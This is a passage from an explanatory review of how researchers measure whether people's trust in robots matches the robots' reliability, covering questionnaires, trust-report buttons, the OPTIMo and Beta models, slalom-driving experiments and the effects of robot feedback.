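| C | −20 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

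Operator C has the largest average error of the four, but a researcher who checked only whether trust and reliability moved together would rate C as highly as D.

Over-trust and under-trust can be equal in total but cause different amounts of harm. In the 100-segment run, the user who reacts 10 segments late over-trusts the robot for 10 segments and later under-trusts it for another 10. If her trust switches between 95 and 50, the two totals are equal and her mean gap is zero. But when robot failures are three times as harmful as manual ones, nearly all of her extra loss comes from the over-trust. The totals measure how well her trust matches the robot's reliability, but calculating the harm also requires her own success rate and how harmful each kind of failure is.

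In a laboratory experiment, researchers can set a robot's reliability and know when it drops, but elsewhere they have to estimate it from results. If the robot's true reliability is 60%, an estimate from its last ten boxes will be off by about 12 percentage points on average, so even perfectly aligned trust would seem to be off by that much. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 96 boxes, and the light might change again before the robot had passed them all.

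### Asking the user

Researchers have traditionally measured trust with a questionnaire after the run. Two common questionnaires are Muir's, from early research on industrial automation, and a scale for automated systems that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. According to a project report on the research grant website Grantome, the team from Carnegie Mellon and Lowell validated existing measures of trust in software systems for use with robots.

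A questionnaire after the run can't show when trust changed. Desai and colleagues also pointed out in 2013 that such ratings are subject to the primacy-recency effect, in which the beginning and end of an experience influence people more than the middle. In the 100-segment run, the dark block is in the middle. A user whose trust correctly fell to 50 there and then recovered might report 95 at the end. Compared with the robot's average reliability of 81.5, this would look like over-trust of 13.5 points, even though her trust matched the robot's reliability in every segment.

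Asking users to rate their trust more often gives a more detailed record but interrupts the task. Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, plan to use an online sorting game that stops the conveyor belt every 20 pieces so players can rate their trust in the automated agent and in their own ability. Pausing is harder with a vehicle, since stopping it to ask a question changes the task.

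A slider lets users report their trust whenever they choose. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), people commanded a remote robot arm that sorted cargo on a simulated space station, with a trust slider beside the video. A still slider is hard to interpret. The user's trust may be steady, or she may be too busy to move the slider, which is most likely when something has just gone wrong.

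*Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes experiments by Desai and Yanco in which participants regularly pressed a button to report whether their trust had risen (+1), fallen (−1) or stayed the same (0). Pressing a button takes less thought than choosing a number. The running sum of the answers gives a curve of trust over the run. The area under the trust curve (AUTC) summarises it in one number, although Xu uses the term for the running sum itself.

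The area under the trust curve reflects when trust changed, which the final sum does not. Suppose that, over ten prompts, one user reports a fall in trust at the second prompt, another reports a fall at the ninth, and neither reports any other change. Both finish at −1. But adding up the height of the curve at each prompt gives −9 for the first user and −2 for the other, because the first user's trust was lower for nine prompts and the other's for only two.

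AUTC has no starting level, and every press counts equally. A user whose trust falls from 90 to 50 records the same −1 as one whose trust falls from 90 to 88. The curve can therefore show when trust changed and in which direction, but not whether it was too high, so it would not distinguish Operator C from Operator D.

Reporting trust during a task can be difficult, even with buttons. In Xu's study of people supervising a simulated drone, an icon and a vibrating gamepad prompted them every 5 to 10 seconds to report changes in their trust. During pilot runs, people often pressed "trust gained" or "trust lost" by accident. Xu then told participants to press "unchanged" by default, but several still found it hard to resist the other buttons. Earlier participants had also struggled to put a number on their trust as it changed, so Xu added labels along the rating scale.

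### Warnings and mode switches

A robot can record the user's actions without interrupting her. Kaniarasu and colleagues introduce measures for real-time alignment in the abstract of their 2013 paper on trust alignment, but do not define them there. *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes* (Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2012) defines two possible signs of falling trust.

The researchers used data from the experiment in which Desai and colleagues varied a robot's reliability on a slalom course. After each wrong turn, the driver heard an audio warning giving the number of wrong turns so far and the penalty. For each change of autonomy level, the researchers measured the time since the last warning and counted the warnings since the previous change. If warnings came at 60, 75 and 95 seconds and the driver changed the level at 103 seconds, the time would be 8 seconds and the count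 3. The count would then return to zero.

Only 39 of the 400 switches followed a warning, so the measures provide no information about most switches. They also can't detect a fall in trust that doesn't lead to a switch.

Among participants who switched after a warning, those who had received more warnings reported lower trust on the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues. The correlation was −0.40, so the number of warnings accounted for only about 16% of the variation in trust. Participants who had received more warnings also responded more slowly to the latest one (correlation 0.475), which the researchers compare to people paying less attention to repeated alarms.

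Surprisingly, participants with more warnings spent more time in full autonomy, with a correlation of 0.42. Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that when a robot keeps failing, users can't tell its failures from their own, so they accept the easier way of controlling it.

How the researchers counted warnings may explain some of this result. The count returns to zero at each switch, so users who stay in one mode accumulate more warnings. Users who stay in autonomous mode while the robot is unreliable also see more of its mistakes, which could lower their trust. In that case, heavy use of autonomy would have caused the low trust, whether or not users could tell whose mistakes they were. The correlations can't separate these explanations.

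Under either explanation, the robot could not safely infer high trust from heavy use of its autonomous mode. The number of warnings is a better sign of falling trust, but it also partly reflects the robot's performance. If an analyst measured trust by the number of warnings and compared that with the robot's failures, the two would match to some extent simply because both count wrong turns.

The time since the last warning is also an ambiguous measure of trust. Participants took longest to respond when reliability dropped near the start of the run, which the researchers attribute to participants recognizing the drop more slowly. A long delay may therefore mean that the user still trusts the robot, or that she is new to it and doesn't yet understand the warnings.

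### OPTIMo

A program can estimate a user's trust by combining several kinds of evidence instead of relying on one action. The Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo), which Xu and Dudek published in 2015, estimates a supervisor's trust from the robot's performance, how often she takes over, and any trust reports she gives. More recent work, such as *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024), also estimates trust during the task.

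Xu tested OPTIMo with 21 people who supervised a drone as it followed coastlines, roads and other boundaries. They could take over the steering at any time, but earned points more slowly while steering. This made an intervention a better sign of distrust than it would have been without the penalty.

OPTIMo divides the task into time windows of, for example, three seconds. In each window, it records how well the robot's software is working, whether the user intervenes, and whether she has another reason to do so, such as a change of target. It also records any button presses and ratings. The program keeps a probability for each of 300 possible trust levels between 0 and 1, rather than choosing a single value, and updates these probabilities in two steps.

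In the prediction step, OPTIMo calculates how each possible level of trust is likely to change:

expected trust = previous trust + *b* + *c* × performance + *d* × change in performance.

Performance is 1 when the software is working and 0 when it fails. The weights *b*, *c* and *d* differ between users. For one participant, they were −0.0089, 0.0153 and 0.0029. Three seconds of steady good performance therefore raised expected trust by 0.0064. The first three seconds of a failure lowered it by 0.0118, and each further three seconds by 0.0089. The program also spreads the probabilities around these values, because trust doesn't change exactly as the formula predicts.

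In the correction step, the estimator compares its prediction with what the user does. Suppose the user's trust is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4, and the user would intervene 10% of the time at 0.8 and 50% of the time at 0.4. An intervention then makes the lower level five times as likely as the higher one, and the trust estimate falls from 0.60 to about 0.47. If the user had been told to change targets, the intervention would be weaker evidence of distrust. A recent button press or rating adjusts the probabilities in the same way.

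The program repeats these steps for each window, starting from the latest probabilities. To find a user's personal weights, it estimates her most likely history of trust, adjusts the weights to fit that history, and repeats both steps until the weights barely change. Xu trained the program on each participant's first five sessions and tested it on the next five.

OPTIMo's typical error in predicting participants' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.16 with three-second windows and 0.12 with one window per session. A simpler formula, fitted to all participants together, had an error of 0.14, but it used information about the drone's performance that would not usually be available during a flight. OPTIMo's advantage is that it can produce a reasonable estimate every few seconds.

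An error of 0.16 is still large for measuring alignment. Operator A's trust is never wrong by more than 0.15, so OPTIMo might not reliably detect the problem. OPTIMo's predictions correlated significantly with the ratings of only 7 of the 21 participants, compared with 8 for the running sum of button presses. But with five test ratings per person, a correlation has to be about 0.8 to count as significant even by Xu's lenient standard, so the test could easily have missed weaker relationships.

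Using OPTIMo to test for alignment is also partly circular, because its prediction step assumes that trust rises when the robot performs well and falls when it performs badly. If a user doesn't notice that the robot has started to fail, she won't intervene. OPTIMo treats this as evidence of trust, but its prediction step keeps lowering the estimate. It may therefore underestimate how much she over-trusts the robot. This matters less if the robot only needs a rough estimate to decide when to ask for help.

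Trust can't be observed directly, so a model's estimate of it has to be checked against another measure. *A Three-Layered Framework for Estimating Human Trust in Robots During Repeated Interactions*, by Alzahrani, Robinson and Ahmad, compared a calculated trust score with questionnaire scores over four sessions with a small humanoid robot. The questionnaire scores significantly predicted the calculated ones, which they had not done for an earlier version of the model. This is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the two scores agree, because a calculated score that was always 20 points too high could still correlate perfectly with the questionnaire.

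### Gaze and physiological signals

A user's body may provide evidence of trust even when she does nothing. Green and Iqbal (2025), in *Using Physiological Measures, Gaze, and Facial Expressions to Model Human Trust*, asked 30 people to supervise a robot arm stacking blocks that represented sandwich ingredients, while dividing their attention between the robot and word searches. For half of the participants, the robot misplaced an ingredient in each of the last two sandwiches.

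A wristwatch and finger sensors recorded pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance, which changes with sweating. Eye-tracking glasses recorded gaze, and a camera recorded facial expressions. After each four-minute task, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on Muir's questionnaire. The researchers then trained six kinds of machine-learning model to predict these ratings.

The best program used gaze and all three physiological signals, and was correct 97.5% of the time. Programs using gaze alone were correct up to 72.8% of the time, perhaps because people who trusted the robot spent more time looking at their word searches. Those using facial expressions alone were correct at most 57.7% of the time, and adding facial expressions to the best combination reduced its accuracy to 75.0%.

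The 97.5% figure probably overstates how well the program would work with a new person. The researchers divided each task into 30-second windows that started 10 seconds apart, so neighbouring windows shared 20 seconds of data. They gave every window from a task the same trust rating. A four-minute task produces about 22 windows, so 30 people doing four such tasks produce about 2,640 windows but only 120 ratings.

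Green and Iqbal tested the programs by training them on nine tenths of the data and predicting the rest, but they don't report keeping each person's data together. If windows from the same task were in both the training and test data, a program could identify the task from the person's skin temperature and conductance and repeat the rating from training, without learning how these signals relate to trust. Training on 29 people and testing on the other one would rule this out.

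The ratings were also unevenly distributed. Many of the weaker programs were correct about 55% of the time, which may not be much better than always guessing the most common rating.

Predicting these ratings accurately would not show that the program can follow trust from moment to moment, because the windows before and after a mistake have the same label. This would be true even if someone's trust fell sharply when the robot misplaced an ingredient. The researchers plan to test a real-time version in further studies. To show that it can measure alignment, those studies would need to collect trust reports before and after the robot's reliability changes within the same task.

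### Putting trust and reliability on the same scale

A basic objection to all the gap measures is that a trust rating is not a probability. A user may expect the robot to succeed 95% of the time but rate her trust at 70 out of 100 because she never rates anything higher. If the robot does succeed 95% of the time, subtracting 95 from her rating gives 25 points of under-trust, even though her expectation is exactly right. Converting scores from a five-point questionnaire into percentages doesn't solve this problem, because the percentages still don't refer to the robot's chance of success.

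A researcher can measure trust by asking the user to predict how often the robot will succeed: "Of the next ten boxes, how many will the robot pass on the correct side?" The answer can be compared directly with the robot's reliability because both have the same unit. Asking about each function separately also lets the user report that they expect poor route-finding but good collision avoidance.

People may find such questions hard to answer, and a bet can make them easier. For example, the researcher can let the user choose between winning a dollar if the robot passes the next box correctly and winning a dollar if a coin lands heads. Choosing the robot suggests that she thinks it has more than a 50% chance of success. Repeating the choice with other known odds in place of the coin's can narrow down her estimate.

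Expected success covers only part of what Lee and See mean by trust, because it leaves out the user's view of the robot's process and purpose. Asking a user for repeated predictions may also make her think more carefully about the robot than she normally would, which could improve the alignment the researcher is trying to measure. Including a group that isn't asked for predictions would show whether the two groups switch modes differently.

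Researchers can also translate each person's ratings into probabilities. Suppose a user gives a trust rating of 40 to a robot that is 50% reliable and 70 to one that is 90% reliable. If her ratings rise evenly with reliability, a rating of 55 corresponds to 70% reliability. This works only if she knows both robots' reliability when she rates them. If she over-trusted them, researchers would mistake her over-trust for her normal use of the scale and remove it from later results.

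Researchers can also measure only changes in trust, not its level. They don't need a common scale for trust and reliability to find out whether trust fell after reliability did, or how long it took. AUTC is suitable for this, but measuring only changes can't reveal persistent over-trust or under-trust.

Researchers can also judge the user's decisions. If they know the robot's reliability, the user's own success rate and how serious each kind of failure is, they can count how often she chose the wrong control mode and calculate how much worse the results were as a result. When the user and robot share control simultaneously, researchers can compare the weight she gave the robot's input with the weight that would have produced the best performance, as Gibo and colleagues did.

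Goroza and colleagues plan to measure trust, reliance and capability on scales with a true zero. In their game, players sort pieces on a conveyor belt. The belt's speed is first adjusted until the player can sort 80% of the pieces alone. An automated agent that can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time then joins. The player starts with all the work and can pass a share of it to the agent. The researchers intend to recruit about 100 people and compare trust, reliance and capability with one another.

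Matching reliance to capability isn't always the best choice, however. Suppose a player can handle 80% of the pieces without mistakes but has no time for the rest, and the agent sorts 80% of whatever she gives it. If she matches her reliance to its capability by delegating 80% of the pieces, together they sort 20% + 64% = 84%. If she delegates only the 20% she can't handle, they sort 80% + 16% = 96%. The better choice would count as under-reliance under a measure based on matching percentages.

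Judging a user's decisions can't replace measuring their trust, because different levels of trust can lead to the same choice. Reliance also depends on the user's self-confidence, as Williams and colleagues point out.

Asking a user to predict both the robot's success rate and her own can show whether trust or self-confidence led to a wrong choice. Suppose the robot succeeds 95% of the time, the user succeeds 80% of the time by hand, all failures are equally bad, and she chooses to drive by hand. If she predicts 60% for the robot and 80% for herself, she trusts the robot too little. If she predicts 95% for the robot and 97% for herself, she overestimates her own driving. If both predictions are correct, neither explains her choice, and the researcher should ask whether she knew how to change modes or just preferred to drive.

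## How trust changes when a robot succeeds or fails

A user's trust in a robot usually falls when the robot makes a mistake and rises again after it performs well for a while. Trust stays aligned with the robot's reliability only if these changes are the right size and come at the right time. The team from Lowell and Carnegie Mellon studied these changes in two experiments, published a year apart, in which people drove a real robot whose reliability dropped during the run.

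### The slalom experiments

In the 2012 experiment, Desai and colleagues had participants drive a robot through a slalom course as quickly as possible, without hitting anything and while passing each box on a specified side. Lewis and colleagues describe boxes with labels such as "turn right", which the operator could read through the robot's camera, and QR codes that the robot supposedly read. The robot actually followed a route the researchers had chosen in advance, so when it turned the wrong way, it appeared to have misread a code.

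In *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation* (Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues, 2012), participants could let the robot drive itself or switch to a shared mode, in which they drove with some protection against collisions. A secondary task kept their workload high, so they needed the autonomous mode to finish everything in time. The researchers expected participants to trust the robot less when it became unreliable, and to switch to the shared mode.

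Reliability dropped early in some runs, midway through others and late in others. The researchers varied the order of these conditions between participants, who filled in Jian and colleagues' trust questionnaire after each run.

The 2013 experiment added trust reports during the run, which the researchers summarised as the area under the trust curve (AUTC). According to *Designing Robots for Humans*, Yanco's slides about her group's work, 12 people drove without feedback about the robot's confidence and another 16 drove with it. Besides following the path, they had to complete a camera placement task and report their trust. Their pay depended on their time, the number of hits and wrong turns, and how much of the secondary work they completed.

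### Early, middle and late drops

In the 2012 experiment, drops in the robot's reliability affected participants' trust, as well as when and how often they changed modes. According to Lewis and colleagues, the trust participants reported in questionnaires fell most when the robot became unreliable in the middle or final part of the run. These results alone would suggest that an early drop is fairly harmless.

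Using reports made during the runs in 2013, Desai and colleagues found that early drops in reliability reduced trust. Questionnaires after the run did not show this loss because the robot had been working well again for some time when participants answered. Yanco reports that early drops affected real-time trust differently from middle or late ones.

AUTC counts an early fall in trust for longer than a late one, so a lower value after an early drop doesn't necessarily mean that people react more strongly to early failures.

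The choice of questionnaire may explain some of the difference between the two kinds of measurement. Lewis and colleagues cite a study in which changes in reliability affected scores on other trust scales but not the scale by Jian and colleagues. However, Yanco's slides for the 2013 experiment report scores from Muir's questionnaire, and those don't show the early loss of trust either. The delay before the question therefore probably matters more than its wording.

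The timing of the drop also affected how people used the robot. Kaniarasu and colleagues counted 181 mode changes in runs with a middle drop, 125 with an early drop and 94 with a late one. The evidence on how quickly participants switched modes is less clear. The researchers cite an analysis in which participants left the autonomous mode half as quickly after a middle drop as after an early one, but in their own analysis of switches that followed a warning, responses were slowest with early drops. That analysis included only 11 switches from early-drop runs, so it is weak evidence that people are slow to notice when a new robot starts failing.

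### Trust lags behind reliability

Desai and colleagues also found that trust has inertia, meaning that it tends to stay where it is after the robot's reliability changes. Lee and Moray had seen something similar in industrial automation. When faults continued from one trial to the next, trust reached its lowest point only after six trials, then gradually recovered despite the ongoing faults.

The delay is easier to explain than the recovery. After one or two faults, an operator can't tell whether conditions have changed or she was just unlucky. But by the time her trust began to rise, she had seen more faults than before. She may have learned to work around them, so that she and the automation performed better together even though the automation itself had not improved. Lewis and colleagues report that faults people know about in advance don't necessarily lower their trust, and that faults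 of varying size lower it more than large constant ones. Both results suggest that a fault lowers trust less when people can predict it.

That reaction is reasonable if trust means confidence in achieving the goal with the automation's help. It causes a problem when the user has to decide who should drive the next segment, because predicting a robot's failure doesn't prevent it. If a robot always turns the wrong way at blue boxes, the user should take over at those boxes and trust it elsewhere.

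Users may also take longer to return to a robot's autonomy after it improves than they took to leave it. Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) describe this pattern in the 2012 slalom experiment in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*. In the same passage, they also write that participants switched *to* autonomy when reliability fell, which is hard to reconcile with this pattern and is probably a slip.

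A Grantome report on the whole project describes the effect of failures on trust as direct and immediate. This is compatible with inertia, because trust can start to fall at the first failure but reach the right level only after many more failures.

### Trust and the driver's own actions

In 2012, Desai and colleagues used a regression to compare how strongly features of the robot, the person and the situation predicted trust. Participants' trust was more closely related to their own actions than to the robot's performance.

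If a driver's trust in a robot depends mostly on how she drove, it can fail to match the robot's reliability even when she has seen all of the robot's mistakes. Pan and colleagues found a related pattern in blended control, where participants who tracked a path poorly reported less trust in the robot.

The regression doesn't prove that people's actions determine their trust, though. A driver who distrusts the robot takes over more often, so her actions may result from her trust. Her driving and the robot's also affect each other, because a wrong turn by the robot can leave her with a difficult manoeuvre.

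Drops in reliability also changed how participants rated their own performance. If a driver's self-confidence falls along with her trust, she may see no reason to take over. Suppose the robot's reliability falls from 0.90 to 0.60 while the driver's own success rate stays at 0.80. Her trust falls to 0.70, but she blames herself for some of the wrong turns, and her self-confidence falls to 0.65. She has noticed the robot getting worse, but she leaves it in control because she still trusts it more than herself.

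According to the project report, operators also trusted the robot more when the researchers reduced their situation awareness. This is likely because they saw fewer of its mistakes. An operator who loses her view of the robot should become less certain about how well it is doing, but she has no reason to trust it more.

### What feedback changed

Two groups of eight participants in the 2013 experiment received feedback, and each group saw a different kind of indicator of the robot's confidence. Yanco reports that feedback made no difference to trust but led to a better strategy for allocating control. It also increased the participants' workload and made them change modes more often. She concludes that a robot should give feedback only when it is failing.

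In this experiment, people used the robot better without reporting more or less trust in it. An operator can treat a low-confidence signal as an instruction to take over without changing her general opinion of the robot, just as she may keep the same trust in a colleague who admits to being unsure about one job.

Feedback may change alignment even if it doesn't change the average level of trust. Average trust would stay the same, for example, if feedback turned every operator like A, whose trust never changed, into one like D, whose trust followed the robot's reliability.

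The participants without feedback were also older, with an average age of 37, compared with 22 for those with feedback. In the small study by Mason and colleagues, older participants tended to trust robots less in general (correlation −0.61). If the same was true here, the younger feedback group would have trusted the robot more from the start, which could have hidden a fall in trust caused by the feedback. With only 28 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

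The team's project report states that status feedback "can improve trust" and increases workload, whereas Yanco's slides show no difference in trust. The report covers several years of experiments, so it may refer to other results. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), one of four kinds of feedback clearly raised trust in a sorting task, and none did in a shelving task.

### Why one failure can outweigh several successes

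*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes an experiment in which 75 people viewed images and later had to recognise them with the help of an automated aid. Over 40 trials, the aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did.

The effect of a robot's error can last a long time. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* reports that people who had seen a robot make an error continued to rate its reliability lower even when it made no more errors, though their ratings slowly improved. They also remained less confident in their own assessments than people who had never seen an error.

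Guo and Yang's Beta model describes this kind of learning with two running totals, *a* for successes and *b* for failures:

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

The name comes from the Beta distribution, a probability curve over values between 0 and 1. Its average is *a* / (*a* + *b*), and it narrows as *a* and *b* grow, as if the user were becoming more certain. Each success adds a fixed amount to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed amount to *b*. These weights differ between people, and the weight of a failure is usually larger.

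Suppose a user starts with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, so her trust is 0.80. Each success adds 1 to *a*, and each failure adds 3 to *b*. After one failure, *b* is 5 and her trust is 8/13, or 0.62. Her trust returns to 0.80 after 12 successes, when *a* reaches 20. If a failure added 1 to *b* instead of 3, her trust would fall only to 0.73, and four successes would restore it.

The larger weight also makes trust too low in the long run. If the robot's reliability is *r*, the average success adds *r* to *a* per attempt, while failures add 3 × (1 − *r*) to *b*. Over many attempts, trust approaches

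*r* / (*r* + 3 × (1 − *r*)).

| Robot's reliability | Long-run trust if failures count three times |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 |

A user's trust in a robot that is 90% reliable thus ends up at 0.75, however long she works with it, because she interprets all her experience in the same way. If she succeeds 80% of the time by hand and knows it, she will refuse to use any robot that is between 80% and about 92% reliable.

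Giving failures more weight can still lead to good decisions. When a robot failure is three times as bad as a manual one, this user should rely on the robot only if its reliability is above 0.93. Her biased trust leads her to rely on it above 0.92, which is close to the right threshold. But she may count the harm twice if she lowers her trust after each failure and then requires more trust before relying on the robot because failures are serious.

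### Why a long record slows trust down

If successes and failures have equal weights, the Beta model has no long-run bias, so the user's trust in a robot that is 90% reliable eventually reaches 0.90. But later results change trust less, because the total counts of successes and failures keep growing.

Suppose the robot has passed 9 out of 10 boxes correctly when the light gets worse and its reliability falls to 0.60. If it then passes exactly 60% of boxes correctly, the user's trust falls to 0.80 after five more boxes. If the robot had first passed 90 out of 100 boxes correctly, the same fall would take 50 boxes. The longer record justifies more certainty about how the robot works in good light, but it is weak evidence of how the robot works in poor light.

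This may help explain why early drops in reliability affect trust differently from later ones. If each failure counts three times, one failure lowers trust from 0.80 to 0.62 when the success and failure totals add up to 10, but only to 0.78 when they add up to 100. Trust therefore falls much more immediately after an early failure than after a later one.

The model fits the 2012 questionnaires less well. Its totals don't record the order of events, so an early drop and a late one that caused the same number of failures would leave a user with the same trust at the end of the run. But the questionnaires showed lower trust after middle and late drops. People may give recent events more weight, and Lewis and colleagues cite some evidence that only the most recent experiences affect judgements of trust.

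The model can include forgetting by shrinking both totals before each new result. If the user keeps 90% of each total and weights successes and failures equally, the totals can never sum to more than 10. Her trust then falls from 0.90 to below 0.80 within four boxes after the light changes, even after a thousand successes.

The disadvantage is that her trust also changes when the robot's reliability doesn't. A single failure lowers her trust from 0.90 to 0.81, no matter how long the robot's record is. People seem willing to accept this risk. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), a virtual-reality experiment with a simulated robot arm, participants judged the arm's reliability before they had enough evidence. A robot that is still 90% reliable fails at least twice in five attempts about 8% of the time, so someone who took two failures in five attempts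 as proof of a change would often be wrong.

### Different users and shorter timescales

The Beta model fits some users better than others. Guo and Yang identify three kinds of user: Bayesian decision makers, who update their trust much as the model predicts; oscillators, whose trust swings widely; and disbelievers, whose trust stays low.

These differences affect what a better robot could achieve. A long run of successes should raise a Bayesian decision maker's trust, but it may do little for a disbeliever, who needs some other reason to give the robot a chance. An oscillator's trust may be correct on average, but she could still hand over control or take it back at the wrong moment because of the robot's latest success or failure.

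The original model counts a task as a success or failure only once it is complete. But if a robot arm takes a minute to carry a tile across a table, the user may lose trust before the task ends, when the arm starts moving in the wrong direction. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* therefore extends the model to individual steps within a task.

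A person guides the arm by hand to demonstrate the task. The software uses these demonstrations to learn a reward function, which scores each of the robot's movements between −1 and 1. A threshold on this score separates good movements from bad ones. The software then fits six quantities to the person's trust reports: the weights of success and failure, the two starting totals, the threshold, and a constant for how much trust depends on its history. This constant allows the software to represent forgetting.

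This method estimates trust at each of the 20 steps in a task. But during training, the person reports trust only after the robot has finished, so the estimated changes within the task depend heavily on the assumption that trust follows the reward. If the person looks away while the robot makes a bad movement, the estimate will fall even though her trust doesn't.

### Recovery over several runs

Trust can recover after failures when users see the robot work well again. Mason and colleagues asked 12 people to drive a small robot through arrow mazes taped on the floor while they walked beside it. A tablet on the robot recommended a route, which participants could ignore. Participants thought the robot had worked out the route itself, but an experimenter was sending the directions.

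The robot gave everyone good directions in the first and last of four runs. In between, it led them on a long detour in one run and to a dead end or round a loop in the other. Trust ratings fell during the two bad runs and recovered in the last one. Several people had given the maximum rating of 10 after the first run, but nobody did after the last.

The drops in trust were not statistically significant, but they resemble the pattern in the Beta model. Most participants trusted the robot from the beginning, with ratings above 7 out of 10 after the first run, which made them vulnerable to the first bad advice. Of the six people who encountered the dead end right after a good run, five followed the robot all the way into it. The mazes were simple enough to solve without help, so these participants could have noticed the problem by looking ahead.

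People can also misjudge good performance. One participant, who was concentrating more on driving properly than on following the directions, went the wrong way and then gave the robot low ratings, although its directions had been correct. Another recognised a maze from an earlier run and took the long route the robot had recommended then, although the robot had since improved and would have suggested a shorter one.

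Chiou and colleagues studied trust over five runs with a simulated rescue robot. Their 20 participants guided it to a victim and back, either steering it themselves or setting destinations for it to reach autonomously. Ten of them decided alone when to switch between these modes. The other ten used mixed-initiative control, in which the robot's software could also switch modes, and did so when the robot was moving towards its goal less effectively than a planning program predicted.

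In every run, artificial noise disturbed the robot's laser scanner for 30 seconds, which made its autonomous driving worse. At another time, participants spent 30 seconds on puzzles comparing rotated shapes, which made their own driving worse. They answered questions about trust after each run.

| Average rating out of 5 | First run | Fifth run |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in robot, mixed initiative | 4.60 | 4.90 |
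| Trust in self, mixed initiative | 3.75 | 4.50 |
| Trust in robot, user switches alone | 4.35 | 4.55 |
| Trust in self, user switches alone | 4.15 | 4.70 |

Both increases were statistically significant in the mixed-initiative group, but neither was in the other group. Chiou and colleagues suggest that people became more familiar with the mixed-initiative system because they interacted with it more. The groups were small, and trust in the robot was already close to the maximum after the first run, so it had little room to rise.

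The noise lasted equally long in every run, so trust probably rose because of what participants learned rather than because the robot became more reliable. They completed the task faster with practice. In the mixed-initiative group, those who felt that they and the robot understood each other better also finished sooner and changed modes less often. But trust in the robot had no clear relationship with how long people left it in autonomous mode, which was more than three quarters of the total time in both groups.

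These results show that trust can grow as people learn to use a system, but not whether that trust became better aligned with the robot's reliability. Participants gave one rating for the whole run, so someone whose trust fell during the laser noise and someone who didn't notice the noise could both have answered 5. The questions also didn't separate trust in the robot's driving from trust in its decisions to change modes.

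Personality may also affect trust. Among participants who controlled every mode change, those who believed more strongly that they determined events in their own lives trusted the robot less (correlation −0.67). This relationship did not appear in the mixed-initiative group. The study had only ten people in each group and tested many correlations, so this finding needs to be replicated.

### Failures that look worse than they are

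For a given user, the Beta model gives every failure the same weight, but the kind of failure matters. Experimental evidence suggests that people see a robot as much less reliable after it fumbles or forgets an action than after it smoothly carries out the wrong plan. They see it as reliable again if it eventually succeeds, whichever kind of failure came before.

How clumsy a robot looks is a poor measure of how much its mistakes set back the task. A robot that hesitates and bumps a box may lose only a few seconds, while one that turns down the wrong corridor without hesitating may lose several minutes. If the bump reduces trust more, the user may take over from the robot that needs less help.

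In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, participants' trust adjustments also showed an outcome bias and a contrast effect. Outcome bias means judging a decision by how things turned out. An operator with this bias might forgive a robot's wrong turn because she still finished on time, although the next wrong turn could make her fail the run. A contrast effect means judging something by comparison with something else. For example, a robot might seem excellent because the user has just made a mistake herself.

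How a robot interacts with people can affect trust too. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes a pilot study of a robot that held spoken conversations and adapted its responses to each person, with no hidden human operator. Problems in the interaction affected people's comfort and their sense of working well with the robot more than their ratings of its reliability. The paper concludes that trust depends partly on how a robot handles uncertainty and recovers from misunderstandings.

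Part of this effect is compatible with trust alignment, since a robot that asks for clarification instead of guessing may be more likely to do the right thing. But a robot could also gain trust by being pleasant while giving the same wrong answers. Researchers could not tell these two cases apart from a single trust score, but they could by asking separate questions about comfort and expected success.

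### How well ordinary learning works

We can compare these ways of learning on the 100-segment run. The 30 dark segments now come in the middle, with 35 good ones on either side. The robot's reliability is 95% in the good segments and falls to 50% in the dark ones. The user drives whenever her trust is below her own success rate of 0.80. She starts with *a* = 9 and *b* = 1. While she drives, her screen shows where the robot would have gone, so she keeps learning about it.

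The table assumes that the robot's results always match the average.

| How the user learns | Dark segments left to robot | Later good segments driven by hand | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust matches reliability exactly | 0 | 0 | 90.5 |
| Equal weights, no forgetting | 21 | 19 | 81.4 |
| Failures count three times, no forgetting | 4 | 35 | 84.1 |
| Equal weights, keeps 90% of each total | 4 | 11 | 87.7 |

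The user who weights all her experience equally would judge a robot that never changed accurately. Here she does slightly worse than someone who leaves the whole run to the robot, which gives 81.5 successes. She takes over after most of the dark block has passed, and then unnecessarily drives more than half of the remaining good segments.

Counting each failure three times makes her take over much sooner, but she doesn't return to the robot before the end of the run. She would need to see more than 400 good segments for her trust to rise above 0.80 again. If each robot failure were three times as bad as a manual one and both users switched at the same points, she would do almost as well as the user who forgets.

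Without the display of the robot's intended route, none of the three learners would hand control back.

Forgetting gives the best result of the three in this example, but actual results vary around the average. When the forgetful user's trust is 0.95, two failures within four segments bring it below 0.80. This has about a one in five chance of happening during 35 good segments, and she would then take over even though the robot is as reliable as before.

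## Telling the user how reliable the robot is right now

In the comparison of learning methods on the 100-segment run, even the quickest learners left four dark segments to the robot, because they had to see it fail before they trusted it less. Some robots can estimate their own chance of success and show the user the estimate. If the estimate is accurate and she acts on it as soon as the light changes, she gets 90.5 successes, compared with 87.7 for the best of those learners. She also has less reason to take over after two unlucky failures in good light.

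### From the robot's estimate to the user's choice

A display of the robot's reliability can fail because the robot misjudges its chance of success, because the user doesn't notice or understand the display, or because she understands it but doesn't change how much she leaves to the robot.

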